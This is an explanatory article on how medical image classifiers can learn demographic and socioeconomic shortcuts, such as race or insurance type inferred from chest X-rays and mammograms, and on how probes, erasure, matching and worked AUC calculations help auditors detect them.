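# Demographic and socioeconomic shortcuts in radiology and pathology classifiers, and how interpretability methods detect them

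## What a demographic shortcut is and what an audit must show

Hospitals and software companies use image classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to look for disease in X-rays, scans and photographs of tissue slides. These images also carry demographic information. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks that predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) reports weaker but widespread signals of sex, age group and race in 1.3 million pathology slides. A diagnostic model can therefore rely partly on a demographic shortcut, a rule that predicts disease from the patient's group or from something that stands in for the group. Such a rule works only while group and disease correlate in the data.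 An audit tries to establish whether a particular model has learned such a rule and whether the rule harms anyone.

### How a classifier arrives at a score

An X-ray enters the classifier as a grid of brightness values. A neural network passes these values through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer before. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, divide the network into two parts. The backbone turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the features; DenseNet-121, a common design for chest X-rays, produces 1,024 of them. The prediction layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. If h(x) stands for the features of image x, the score is

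s(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b),

where w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The hospital chooses a threshold, and the software flags every patient whose score exceeds it.

Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its scores closer to the labels, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". In the large public collections, the labels mostly come from software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. Training mainly optimises fit to these labels. Nothing in the procedure marks lung tissue as relevant and the lettering in the corner of the film as irrelevant, so the network can learn any pattern that predicts the label.

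*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut, which is a rule that succeeds on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training images is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. It learned location, so it did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the objects moved. The usual test, on a randomly held-out part of the dataset, cannot expose such a rule because that part contains the same correlation.

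Researchers usually evaluate a classifier by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on a threshold, so it can hide errors that appear once a hospital picks one.

### Two clinics and two scanners

Suppose clinics A and B each send 500 patients, of whom 150 are sick at A and 50 at B. The clinics have different scanners, and a model has learned to recognise only the scanner. It gives every patient from A a score of 0.30 and every patient from B a score of 0.10, which are the shares of sick patients at the two clinics.

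The 200 sick and 800 healthy patients form 160,000 pairs. In 150 × 450 = 67,500 pairs, the sick patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, and the model ranks them correctly. In 50 × 350 = 17,500 pairs, the sick patient comes from B and the healthy one from A, and the model ranks them incorrectly. The remaining 75,000 pairs come from a single clinic and tie, so each counts as half. The AUC is therefore (67,500 + 37,500) / 160,000, or 0.66. Within either clinic, all patients have the same score, so every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5. The pooled test makes the model look mildly useful even though it cannot tell sick patients from healthy ones at the same clinic.

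Now suppose that 80% of A's patients and 20% of B's have public insurance, and that insurance is unrelated to sickness within each clinic. With a threshold of 0.2, the model flags everyone from A and no one from B. Of the 370 healthy patients with public insurance, 280 went to A, so 76% of them receive a false alarm, compared with 16% of the 430 healthy patients with private insurance. The model also misses 40 of the 70 sick patients with private insurance, but only 10 of the 130 with public insurance.

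The scanner in this example is a proxy, an image feature that stands in for an attribute the model never received. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists features that diagnostic models have used as shortcuts, including the hospital, the scanner's maker, a surgeon's pen marks on the skin, chest drains and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. Any of these becomes a demographic proxy if it is more common in one group of patients than another.

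Real data resemble the two-clinic example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on the NIH patients.

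They then varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital, keeping 10,000 patients from each and the same overall rate in every training set. With equal rates at the two hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on pooled data and 0.732 on X-rays from a third source in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but all four unbalanced training sets raised the pooled score and lowered the Indiana score.

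Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another of Zech and colleagues' networks distinguished images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two used portable scanners from different makers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The experiments did not examine race or income, but they show how a demographic shortcut could form wherever patient groups use different hospitals or departments.

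### Why hiding race from the model does not prevent this

Most image classifiers never receive the patient's race or insurance. The model in the two-clinic example received neither, yet its errors fell unequally on the two insurance groups. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same failure in a hiring tool that Amazon developed. Gender strongly predicted past hiring decisions, and removing applicants' names would not have hidden it, because the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. An engineer can delete lines from a résumé, but in an X-ray the information may be spread over the whole image. Deleting race from the hospital's records would also make it impossible to check whether the model treats racial groups differently.

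Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social, political and legal construct, distinct from genetic ancestry, and use self-reported race, the category that a patient gives or a record holds. Image features that correlate with this category may reflect where patients receive care and which machine is used, as well as anything about their bodies. The categories are also crude. Askari and Golnari (2026) point out in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* that the race labels for CheXpert, a widely used collection, include Hispanic patients in the other groups.

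### Encoding, reliance and diagnostic gaps

Three different claims often run together in discussions of biased medical AI, and each has its own measurement.

An attribute is encoded in an image or in a model's features if it can be recovered from them. The standard tool for testing this is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the linear form as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of features, and W and b are fitted during training. The probe's AUC on new patients measures how strongly the features encode the attribute.

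Reliance means that a diagnostic prediction changes or loses accuracy when an auditor removes or alters the encoded attribute. A diagnostic gap is a difference between patient groups in error rate or accuracy. Askari and Golnari, for instance, take the share of sick patients whom the model misses in group g and subtract the same share in a reference group r:

Δ = FNR(g) − FNR(r),

where FNR is the false-negative rate.

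A model can encode a patient's race without using it to make a diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues took a network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and fitted a probe to predict race from the features it produced for chest X-rays. The probe reached an AUC of 0.77 to 0.79, about the same as a probe on a network trained to detect disease. Even a probe on a network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. Neither the ImageNet network nor the random one had learned anything about patients, so a successful probe cannot by itself show that a diagnostic model has learned to use race.

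The difference between encoding a patient characteristic and using it can be large in practice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, studied large models trained on many images, whose features researchers reuse for particular diagnoses. Probes recovered sex from the features with an AUC of 0.942, yet removing the linearly encoded information about sex lowered diagnostic AUC by less than 0.001. A small neural network could still recover sex afterwards, with an AUC of 0.97, so the result rules out linear reliance on sex but not more complicated kinds.

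Encoding still matters, because it makes reliance possible. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the probability of disease y given image x as a sum over groups a:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x).

If the image identifies the group almost with certainty, one term dominates, and the model can learn a separate rule for each group. If the image contains little information about the group, the model applies the same blend of rules to every patient. To test this, the researchers relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained on the corrupted labels and tested on correct ones. Across eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, they found no significant loss of accuracy where the AUC for predicting group membership was below 0.9. Above that level, accuracy tended to fall for the mislabelled group but mostly not for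 the other group.

A gap does not imply a shortcut either. Suppose doctors send men for an X-ray later than women, when more fluid has collected around the lungs. A model that measured only the fluid would detect the disease in a larger share of sick men than of sick women, without using sex at all. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) concludes that when a disease looks different in different groups, nobody should expect a model to detect it equally well in all of them, and that a gap on its own is poor evidence of a biased algorithm.

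The make-up of the test set can also produce a gap. On CheXpert, Glocker and colleagues' model wrongly labelled 23% of Black patients' scans that showed a finding as "no finding", compared with 20% for White patients. When they resampled the test set so that the groups had similar ages and disease rates, both figures were 20%. After the same resampling, the model still detected fluid around the lungs less often in Black patients (72% of cases) than in White patients (78%). This remaining gap could come from a shortcut, but it could equally come from wrong labels, which resampling cannot correct.

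Evidence on how the three quantities move together is mixed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained many chest X-ray models with different settings and found that those that encoded age more strongly had larger age gaps in "no finding" errors (correlation 0.82). Kim and colleagues found gaps between racial groups averaging 0.069 AUC, but removing race information lowered diagnostic AUC by an average of only 0.0015. Yang and colleagues trained whole networks and compared error rates at a threshold, whereas Kim and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to fixed features and compared AUCs. A correlation across models also does not establish causation, so an auditor has to measure all three quantities on the model in question.

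*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) uses glaucoma to distinguish two reasons a model may rely on demographic information. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, so a model may take a shortcut and score older-looking eyes higher, which leads to false alarms in healthy older people. But glaucoma and ageing also both change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, so removing every trace of age from the features may remove real signs of glaucoma too. Sharma calls this overlap. Removing age information can reduce accuracy by the same amount in both cases. Comparing patients with and without glaucoma who are the same age and sex can tell the two apart, because only overlapping features still help the model in that comparison.

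### The main image collections

Much of the research uses a few public collections. MIMIC-CXR holds chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, many of them from intensive care and emergency patients, and researchers can link them to hospital records. CheXpert holds more than 220,000 chest X-rays from Stanford in California, with labels for 14 categories of finding. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US government programme, provides digitised tumour slides and genetic data from about 11,000 patients with 33 types of cancer. The samples came from many hospitals.

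### The questions an audit answers

1. Do the images reveal the attribute? The evidence is the AUC of a classifier or probe on patients it has not seen, preferably from a hospital that supplied no training data. If a capable probe finds nothing, reliance is unlikely.

2. Where does the signal come from? The auditor repeats the test while holding a candidate source constant, such as the scanner, the patient's age or the hospital, and checks how far the AUC falls. For tissue slides an important candidate is the site signature, the traces of staining, scanning and processing that identify a laboratory.

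3. Does the diagnosis depend on the signal? This takes an intervention. Erasure removes the directions in the features that carry the attribute and measures what else is lost. Matching sick and healthy patients on the attribute then helps to separate a shortcut from an overlap.

4. What does the model respond to in the image? A saliency map marks the regions that most affected a prediction. A concept vector is a direction in the features that stands for something people can name, such as a pacemaker, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites the features as many units, few of them active at once, in the hope that each matches one concept. A counterfactual image is a copy altered just enough to move the prediction.

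5. Would the audit have found a shortcut? The auditor plants a known shortcut in a model and checks that the method detects it, then runs the same method on a model without one to count false alarms.

6. Are patients harmed? This takes error rates for each group, at the threshold the hospital will actually use and against labels that do not repeat past misdiagnoses. A model can fail here even if the auditor has found no shortcut.

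## Testing whether radiology images reveal race

Neural networks can be trained to predict self-reported race from chest X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Radiologists do no better than chance at the same task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* on removing identifying information from medical images. Researchers agree less about what the networks detect, which could be something in the patient's body or in how the hospital took the image.

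### The procedure

The auditor divides patients whose race is on record into a training group and a test group, with no patient in both. A network is trained on the first group's images to output a score for each racial category. The auditor then calculates an AUC for each category, which measures how well the score separates patients in that category from everyone else. The auditor also runs the same network, without retraining, on images from other hospitals. If the network had learned only a feature specific to one hospital, such as the style of lettering on its films, its AUC would fall towards 0.5.

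If the AUC holds up, the auditor tests possible explanations for it one at a time, such as body-mass index (BMI). The auditor can train a simple model to predict race from BMI alone. If that model's AUC is far below the network's, BMI cannot account for the result by itself. The auditor can also test the network among patients of similar BMI, where BMI is little help in predicting race. Other possible explanations are properties of the image, such as fine texture or the area outside the lungs. The auditor can filter these out or mask them, then retrain the network.

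For a candidate with only two values, a short formula gives the AUC that it could produce alone. If a share p of one group and a share q of the other have portable X-rays, guessing race from that fact gives

AUC = (1 + p − q) / 2.

If a yes-or-no feature is present in 70% of one racial group and 50% of another, that feature alone predicts race with an AUC of 0.60. To reach 0.97, the shares would have to differ by 94 percentage points. A very strong race signal is therefore unlikely to come from a single yes-or-no feature, although several weak features together can produce one.

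### The 2022 study

Gichoya and colleagues carried out this procedure on three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a private set from Emory University in Atlanta. The categories were Asian, Black and White. The researchers left out Hispanic patients, whom the collections record in different ways, and groups too small to analyse. In the Emory set, 47% of patients are Black, compared with 17% in MIMIC-CXR and 5% in CheXpert.

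The main network design reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection used for training, and 0.91 to 0.98 on the other two collections. The lowest AUCs were for Asian patients at Emory, who make up less than 4% of that collection.

Other kinds of image gave similar results from much less data. For chest CT, the researchers used 512 patients from a lung cancer screening trial and averaged the network's scores over each scan's slices. The AUC was 0.96 within the trial, 0.87 at Emory and 0.90 at Stanford, although the Stanford set included only 23 Black patients. The AUC for mammograms was 0.81, but they were not tested outside Emory. It was about 0.92 for neck X-rays, and the paper's tables give either 0.87 or 0.91 for hand X-rays.

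The chest X-ray networks kept most of their accuracy at hospitals that had supplied no training images, so a quirk of one hospital cannot explain the result, though a practice that hospitals share still could. For example, if American hospitals generally X-ray one racial group more often in the emergency department, a network could use that difference to predict race at all of them.

### Body size, disease and age

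BMI alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55 on CheXpert, while the image networks reached 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar BMI. Disease labels alone predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.61, and the network reached 0.91 to 0.95 among MIMIC-CXR patients whose X-rays showed no finding. For mammograms, breast density gave an AUC of 0.54, or 0.61 when combined with age. Gichoya and colleagues also fitted three kinds of model to age, sex, disease and body build together. The best of these reached 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for networks given the images.

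Bone density was another possible explanation, because earlier research had found that it was higher on average in Black patients. The researchers clipped the brightest parts of each X-ray, where bone appears, and retrained the model. The AUC for identifying Black patients was still 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.94 on CheXpert. The researchers acknowledge that some bone may have remained after the clipping.

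A network trained on MIMIC-CXR data with equal disease rates in each racial group reached only 0.75, which fits this pattern less well. Equalising disease rates usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain part of the drop. The score is still well above what the disease labels could achieve, but it is weaker evidence against disease as a partial explanation than the other tests provide.

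All these checks also depend on how well a recorded variable measures what it stands for. Two people with the same BMI can have quite different chests, so the tests rule out recorded BMI but not body shape.

### Filtering, shrinking and cutting the images

The researchers next filtered the images to find out which features carry the signal for race. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on low-pass images lost much of their accuracy only when the filter had visibly degraded the images. Networks trained on high-pass images kept performing well even after all recognisable anatomy had gone and the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays. The signal is therefore not confined to either broad shapes or fine detail.

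Shrinking the images had surprisingly little effect on the AUC, which stayed above 0.95 down to 160 × 160 pixels. Even 4 × 4 images, which preserve the broad pattern of light and dark but are too coarse to show a rib or a letter, gave better than chance results. Adding noise lowered the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring lowered it to 0.64–0.72.

The researchers divided each X-ray into a 3 × 3 grid to check whether one spot revealed race. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image. Networks given only the area outside the lungs did better than those given only the lungs, but both did worse than networks given the whole image. The AUC was still at least 0.67 after the regions that saliency maps had marked as important were covered. Neither a marker in the corner of the film nor any single organ could produce these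 results.

The last tests concerned equipment. Networks trained on images from one type of machine, or from one hospital location, still predicted race well on chest X-rays and mammograms. On photographs of CheXpert images, the AUC fell but stayed above chance. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that the signal did not come from imaging-related stand-ins for race, but they could not isolate any image feature responsible for it.

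### Scanners, views and exposure

William Lotter challenged the imaging part of that conclusion in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (*Nature Communications*, 2024). Sutariya and Petersen (2026) summarise the evidence in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, writing that technical settings such as the x-ray view contribute heavily to a network's ability to recognise race.

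The view is the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, and the beam enters through the back. Staff usually X-ray patients in bed with a portable machine, and the beam enters through the front, which makes the heart look larger. The view depends on how ill the patient is and which department is treating them, and both can differ between racial groups.

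The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Gichoya and colleagues' model of age, sex, disease and body build did not include acquisition settings. Training on a single type of machine does not necessarily hold the exposure, the view or the later processing constant. Gichoya and colleagues also assumed that patients in MIMIC-CXR and in CheXpert had their X-rays taken in the same locations and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". But single hospitals are not uniform, as Zech and colleagues had already found at Mount Sinai. Kim and colleagues report that 60.5% of frontal X-rays in MIMIC-CXR are portable ones taken from the front, so the collection mixes at least two ways of taking the picture.

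The damage tests also do not separate anatomy from acquisition. Exposure and image processing change brightness, contrast and noise over the whole picture, so a signal from them would remain after any one square was removed, and some of it would remain after shrinking or filtering. The same is true of differences in fat and muscle. Sutariya and Petersen cite another finding that a classifier can predict race from only the number of pixels at each grey level, without any of the image's structure, which fits either explanation. But Gichoya and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.5 from the average brightness of different tissues, so any brightness signal must lie in the distribution of grey levels and not in a simple average.

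Most plausibly, image acquisition supplies part of the signal and something else supplies the rest. Differences in practice that recur across American hospitals would explain why the networks transferred so well between them. By the formula above, view alone is unlikely to produce AUCs near 0.97, but view, exposure and processing together could contribute much more than view alone. *Not So Black and White* (Bachina, Garin and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that confounders mediate the prediction of race from chest X-rays. A direct test would match patients on view, machine, exposure and department, retrain the network, and measure how much of the AUC remained.

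Lotter also links image acquisition to underdiagnosis, in which a model labels sick patients as healthy, and reports that correcting for acquisition reduces the bias. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model that does not use race detects 85% of sick patients on standing X-rays and 75% on portable ones. If 70% of the sick patients in one group and 30% in another have standing X-rays, the model detects 82% of sick patients in the first group and 78% in the second. Setting a separate threshold for each view could close this gap, but removing race information from the model would not address its cause.

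A newer line of work asks language models to put the differences into words. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, trained a classifier on 5,000 X-rays each from White, Asian and Black patients, which reached about 75% accuracy. They kept the images that it had labelled White or Asian with more than 95% confidence. A language model then compared small samples of the two sets and proposed differences, and a second model scored each proposal c on the full sets:

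score(c) = average match of c with set A − average match of c with set B.

Several of the top-scoring differences involved medical procedures. The White set had more implanted ports with their tips at a particular point near the heart, and more breathing tubes ending about 3.5 cm above the fork of the windpipe. Seven of the top ten descriptions of the Asian set were of normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs.

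Shen and colleagues conclude that race prediction rests largely on non-biological confounders, but their experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. They did not remove the tubes and ports from the images to see whether the classifier got worse. Their method can also find only differences that a model trained on radiology can describe in words, so it would miss a faint change in contrast across the whole film. On a benchmark of known differences between sets of X-rays, the method's first answer was right 47% of the time. The result gives auditors candidates to test, and medical devices are reasonable ones, but a network that can predict race from a 4 × 4 image must also use other information.

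### A dedicated race model or a probe

Gichoya and colleagues trained entire networks to predict race. An auditor with a finished diagnostic model can instead freeze it and fit a probe. If θ stands for the weights that turn the image x into features h, w for the weights of the final layer, a for the patient's race and L for the training error, the two options are:

- dedicated model: choose θ and w to minimise L(a, w · h_θ(x));
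- probe: keep θ as the diagnostic training left it, and choose only w.

The dedicated model estimates how much race information that design can extract from the images with that amount of data. The probe estimates how much is still easy to read from the features used for diagnosis. The probe usually scores lower because its features weren't trained to predict race. A low probe AUC is therefore weak evidence that the images lack race information, and a dedicated model can have a high AUC even if a particular diagnostic model's features contain little of it.

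In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024) tested density classification and race prediction on the same data, 451,642 mammogram images from 23,057 women at four Emory hospitals. The diagnostic task was to sort breasts into four levels of density, which affects both the risk of cancer and the chance that a radiologist will miss it. A network trained specifically to predict race distinguished Black from White women with an AUC of 0.951.

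They then trained three density networks, froze them, and fitted a new layer to each to predict race. The AUC was 0.792 for the network trained on both Black and White women, 0.808 for the one trained only on Black women, and 0.828 for the one trained only on White women. Because the last two were each trained on a single group, they could not have learned to use race to predict density. Yet their features predicted race slightly better than those of the network trained on both groups. The race information in the density features thus seems to be a by-product of describing mammograms in general.

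An auditor can use the same comparison as a control by training the diagnostic model on one group only and checking whether the probe does any worse. This cannot replace an intervention as a test of whether a model relies on race, but Khara and colleagues also found that the density networks were about equally accurate in Black, White and Asian women, although the training data included no Asian women.

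Every machine in their data came from one manufacturer, so the maker of the scanner cannot explain the AUC of 0.951. Some studies contained only standard digital mammograms, while others also included flat images computed from a 3D scan. Standard-only studies made up 50% of Black women's studies and 53% of White women's, and by the formula above, that difference alone would give an AUC of 0.52. Exposure settings and differences between the four hospitals remain possible sources of the signal. The dedicated model also far exceeded the AUC of 0.81 that Gichoya and colleagues had obtained on Emory mammograms, which shows that a dedicated model's AUC is a lower bound on how much information about race the images contain.

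The distinction between a probe and a dedicated model helps explain some early results that seemed to contradict the 2022 study. Jabbour and colleagues had reported an AUC of only 0.66 for race (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79) from 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues point out that this network was first trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and that only its final layers were then trained on the smaller set. That makes it closer to a probe than to a dedicated model, and the sample was small. Gichoya and colleagues also mention a model by Pierson and colleagues, designed to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, that could not identify race. Because that model was built for a different task, its failure does not show that knee X-rays lack the information.

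Probes differ widely in how well they recover race from diagnostic chest X-ray models. In *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a linear classifier predicted race from a network's features with an AUC of 0.77. Sutariya and Petersen obtained only 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert. As precautions, they used only frontal views and one image per patient, and they randomly rotated and flipped images during training, a form of augmentation that can reduce shortcut learning. They also balanced diseases across four racial groups in their MIMIC-CXR test set. Any of these choices could have lowered the AUC, but how much each contributed is unknown because they applied to every model in the study.

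The same researchers tested the effect of hiding the area around the lungs. Blacking out everything beyond a margin around the lungs barely changed the race AUC on MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, it lowered the race AUC from 0.62 to 0.57 and the diagnostic AUC from 0.742 to 0.696. Cropping the CheXpert images to a rectangle around the lungs lowered the race AUC to 0.59 and left the diagnostic AUC almost unchanged, at 0.738. This agrees with the 2022 finding that some of the race signal lies outside the lungs but a good part lies within them.

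### Foundation models

Many newer systems start from foundation models, the large reusable networks that Kim and colleagues studied. Developers often leave these networks' features frozen, so a probe is the natural test. Six of the models in that study had not been trained on MIMIC-CXR, and four of those had been trained only on ordinary images. Linear probes on these six models distinguished Black from White patients with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.90, averaging 0.83.

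On CheXpert, Askari and Golnari obtained 0.68 for BiomedCLIP (trained on biomedical images and captions), 0.76 for DINOv2 (a general-purpose image model), and 0.78 for RAD-DINO (a radiology model). Medical training thus did not consistently raise or lower the encoding of race. RAD-DINO was trained on CheXpert images, so its figure may be higher than it would be on new data. The two papers' figures are not directly comparable, because Askari and Golnari used more than two racial groups and averaged the features over each patient's images.

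The pattern extends to other models and scans. *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings* reports that features from BiomedCLIP and CXR Foundation reveal ethnicity, age, sex and insurance type. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* finds that the features of models trained on X-rays and text encode more demographic information than humans can recognise. For three-dimensional CT, *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.878 for predicting race.

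Whether a probe detects race can depend on the type of probe. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compared three types on models trained to match images with text. One labelled each patient by the most similar patients in the training set, and its predictions of race were close to chance for almost every model. A linear probe also failed on some models where a small neural network succeeded. Askari and Golnari found no such advantage for a small network on RAD-DINO, where it and a linear probe both reached 0.80. But when Kim and colleagues removed the linearly readable information about race from their features, a small network still recovered race with an AUC of 0.91. An auditor whose linear probe finds nothing should therefore try a nonlinear one before concluding that a model does not encode race.

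## Testing whether X-rays reveal insurance or income

Networks can predict a patient's type of health insurance from a chest X-ray, though much less accurately than they predict race. Using only X-rays labelled as normal, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues report AUCs of about 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (2026). They treat insurance as a stand-in for socioeconomic status and did not try to predict income.

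### The insurance experiment

The paper's first preprint (Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the insurance labels in detail. Patients with Medicaid or Medicare, the two main public programmes in the United States, formed the "public" group, and patients with private insurance formed the other. If a patient's records listed several types, the researchers kept the one that implied the lowest status, ranking Medicaid below Medicare and Medicare below private insurance. They left out patients who paid for their own care.

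The researchers included only patients under 65, because most Americans qualify for Medicare at 65 regardless of income. They used only frontal X-rays labeled "no finding", with no support devices such as tubes or pacemakers. This left 41,571 images from MIMIC-CXR and 10,220 from CheXpert. They trained three network designs on 80% of each collection and tested them on 10%, with no patient in both parts. In the preprint, the best design reached 0.667 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.676 on CheXpert, and the others reached 0.62 to 0.64.

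Each network was tested on images from the same collection it was trained on, so a quirk of one hospital could explain its result. The race networks had passed a harder test, on images from hospitals not included in their training data. There is little evidence of this kind for insurance. Ridley, in *AI can predict patient demographics from chest x-rays*, describes a 2022 study by Jason Adleberg and colleagues, who trained a network on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on images from a New York hospital system. The AUC for insurance was 0.675, but the test used only 150 X-rays. As Chen and colleagues point out, the study also included patients over 65 and patients with chest disease.

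Age is a serious confounder in any study that includes older patients. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained a network to identify Medicaid patients in MIMIC-CXR, with an AUC of 0.70. Ranking the same patients by age alone also gave 0.70. Since another of their networks identified patients aged 60 or over with an AUC of 0.90, the insurance network may have done little more than estimate age.

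Chen and colleagues' age limit removes much of this problem. To check the rest, they trained five kinds of simple model to predict insurance from age, sex and race without the image, and the best reached an AUC of 0.59. By a rough calculation, removing this demographic signal would lower the network's AUC from 0.667 to about 0.64, assuming that the demographic and remaining signals are independent and that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. But the researchers sorted age into only three bands (1–39, 40–49 and 50–64), so the simple models could not distinguish a teenager from someone of 39, whereas an X-ray network can. Measuring the network's AUC among patients of the same age in years, sex and race would be a fairer test.

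They also trained and tested networks on White patients only, so that differences in recorded race could not help. On MIMIC-CXR, two of the three designs did as well as before (0.668 and 0.629), while the third fell from 0.639 to 0.605. A later revision mentions an unexplained drop for two designs on CheXpert. The network therefore does not need race to predict insurance on MIMIC-CXR, but the CheXpert result is less clear. The preprint's abstract said that the signal persists when age, race and sex "are controlled for". The final abstract claims only that demographic features are unlikely to have produced the signal, which is closer to what the experiments tested.

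In the last experiment, Chen and colleagues applied the 3 × 3 grid test from the 2022 race study to the MIMIC-CXR images. Blacking out one square and retraining gave AUCs of 0.633 to 0.657, with the largest drop when the centre square was removed. Keeping only one square gave AUCs of 0.606 (bottom right) to 0.654 (top left). They conclude that the signal is spread out but strongest in the upper and middle chest. The evidence that it is spread out is good, since the top-left square alone gave almost as high an AUC as the whole image. The ranking of regions is less certain, because chance variation between training runs might explain some of the small differences.

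### What insurance type measures

Chen and colleagues call insurance a strong proxy for socioeconomic status. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* more cautiously calls it an "imperfect proxy", on the grounds that Medicaid patients often have low incomes. Medicare is harder to use as a proxy because people under 65 mostly qualify for it through disability. *The Connection Between Social Security Disability Benefits and Health Coverage*, from the US health policy research organisation KFF, reports that 8.3 million people under 65 had Medicare in 2021. About 0.2 million of them qualified through kidney failure without receiving disability payments.

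The age limit therefore leaves only the Medicare patients who qualify because they are ill. Many of them are also poor. According to KFF's *Medicare's Role for People Under Age 65 with Disabilities*, 24% had incomes below $10,000 in 2012. In the same report, 28% of people receiving disability payments in 2014 had qualified because of diseases of the muscles, skeleton or connective tissue, some of which could show on a chest X-ray. A network that separates "public" from "private" patients may be detecting disability as well as poverty.

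Timing also makes the insurance label harder to interpret. Most people on disability benefits wait two years for Medicare, and *SSDI Beneficiaries Had Elevated Mortality During The 2-Year Waiting Period For Medicare* (2026) reports higher death rates during the wait, so some very ill patients still have private cover. Chen and colleagues' rule gives each patient one label for all years, so an X-ray taken under private insurance counts as "public" if the patient later joined Medicare. This probably affects few labels, because their later revision estimates that only about 8% of patients in the hospital records ever changed insurance.

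*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) defines insurance groups differently from Chen and colleagues. It uses each patient's most frequent insurance type and keeps Medicare, Medicaid and private patients separate. Someone with nine privately insured admissions and one under Medicaid is "private" by this rule but "public" by Chen and colleagues', so the two papers' results for "insurance" would not describe the same groups of people.

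### What a model can do with an AUC near 0.7

An AUC of 0.70 is too low to identify an individual's insurance reliably. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, a threshold set to be equally accurate for both groups would classify about 64% of each correctly. A stricter threshold that mislabels only 10% of privately insured patients would correctly identify about 29% of publicly insured ones.

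A diagnostic model could still gain from the signal if insurance and disease correlate. Let A be the AUC for insurance, p the share of sick patients with public insurance and q the same share among healthy patients. If the insurance score is unrelated to disease within each insurance group, using it to rank patients by disease gives

AUC for disease = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(p − q).

Suppose half of patients have public insurance, and the disease affects 20% of the publicly insured and 10% of the privately insured. Then 67% of patients with the disease (p = 0.67) and 47% of those without it (q = 0.47) have public insurance. Predicting disease from recorded insurance alone would give an AUC of 0.60. Predicting it from insurance inferred from the image with an AUC of 0.70 would give only 0.54. A network that can also detect signs of disease would gain little from this shortcut. This fits Jones and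 Glocker's finding that corrupted labels for one group did no significant damage when the AUC for group membership was below 0.9.

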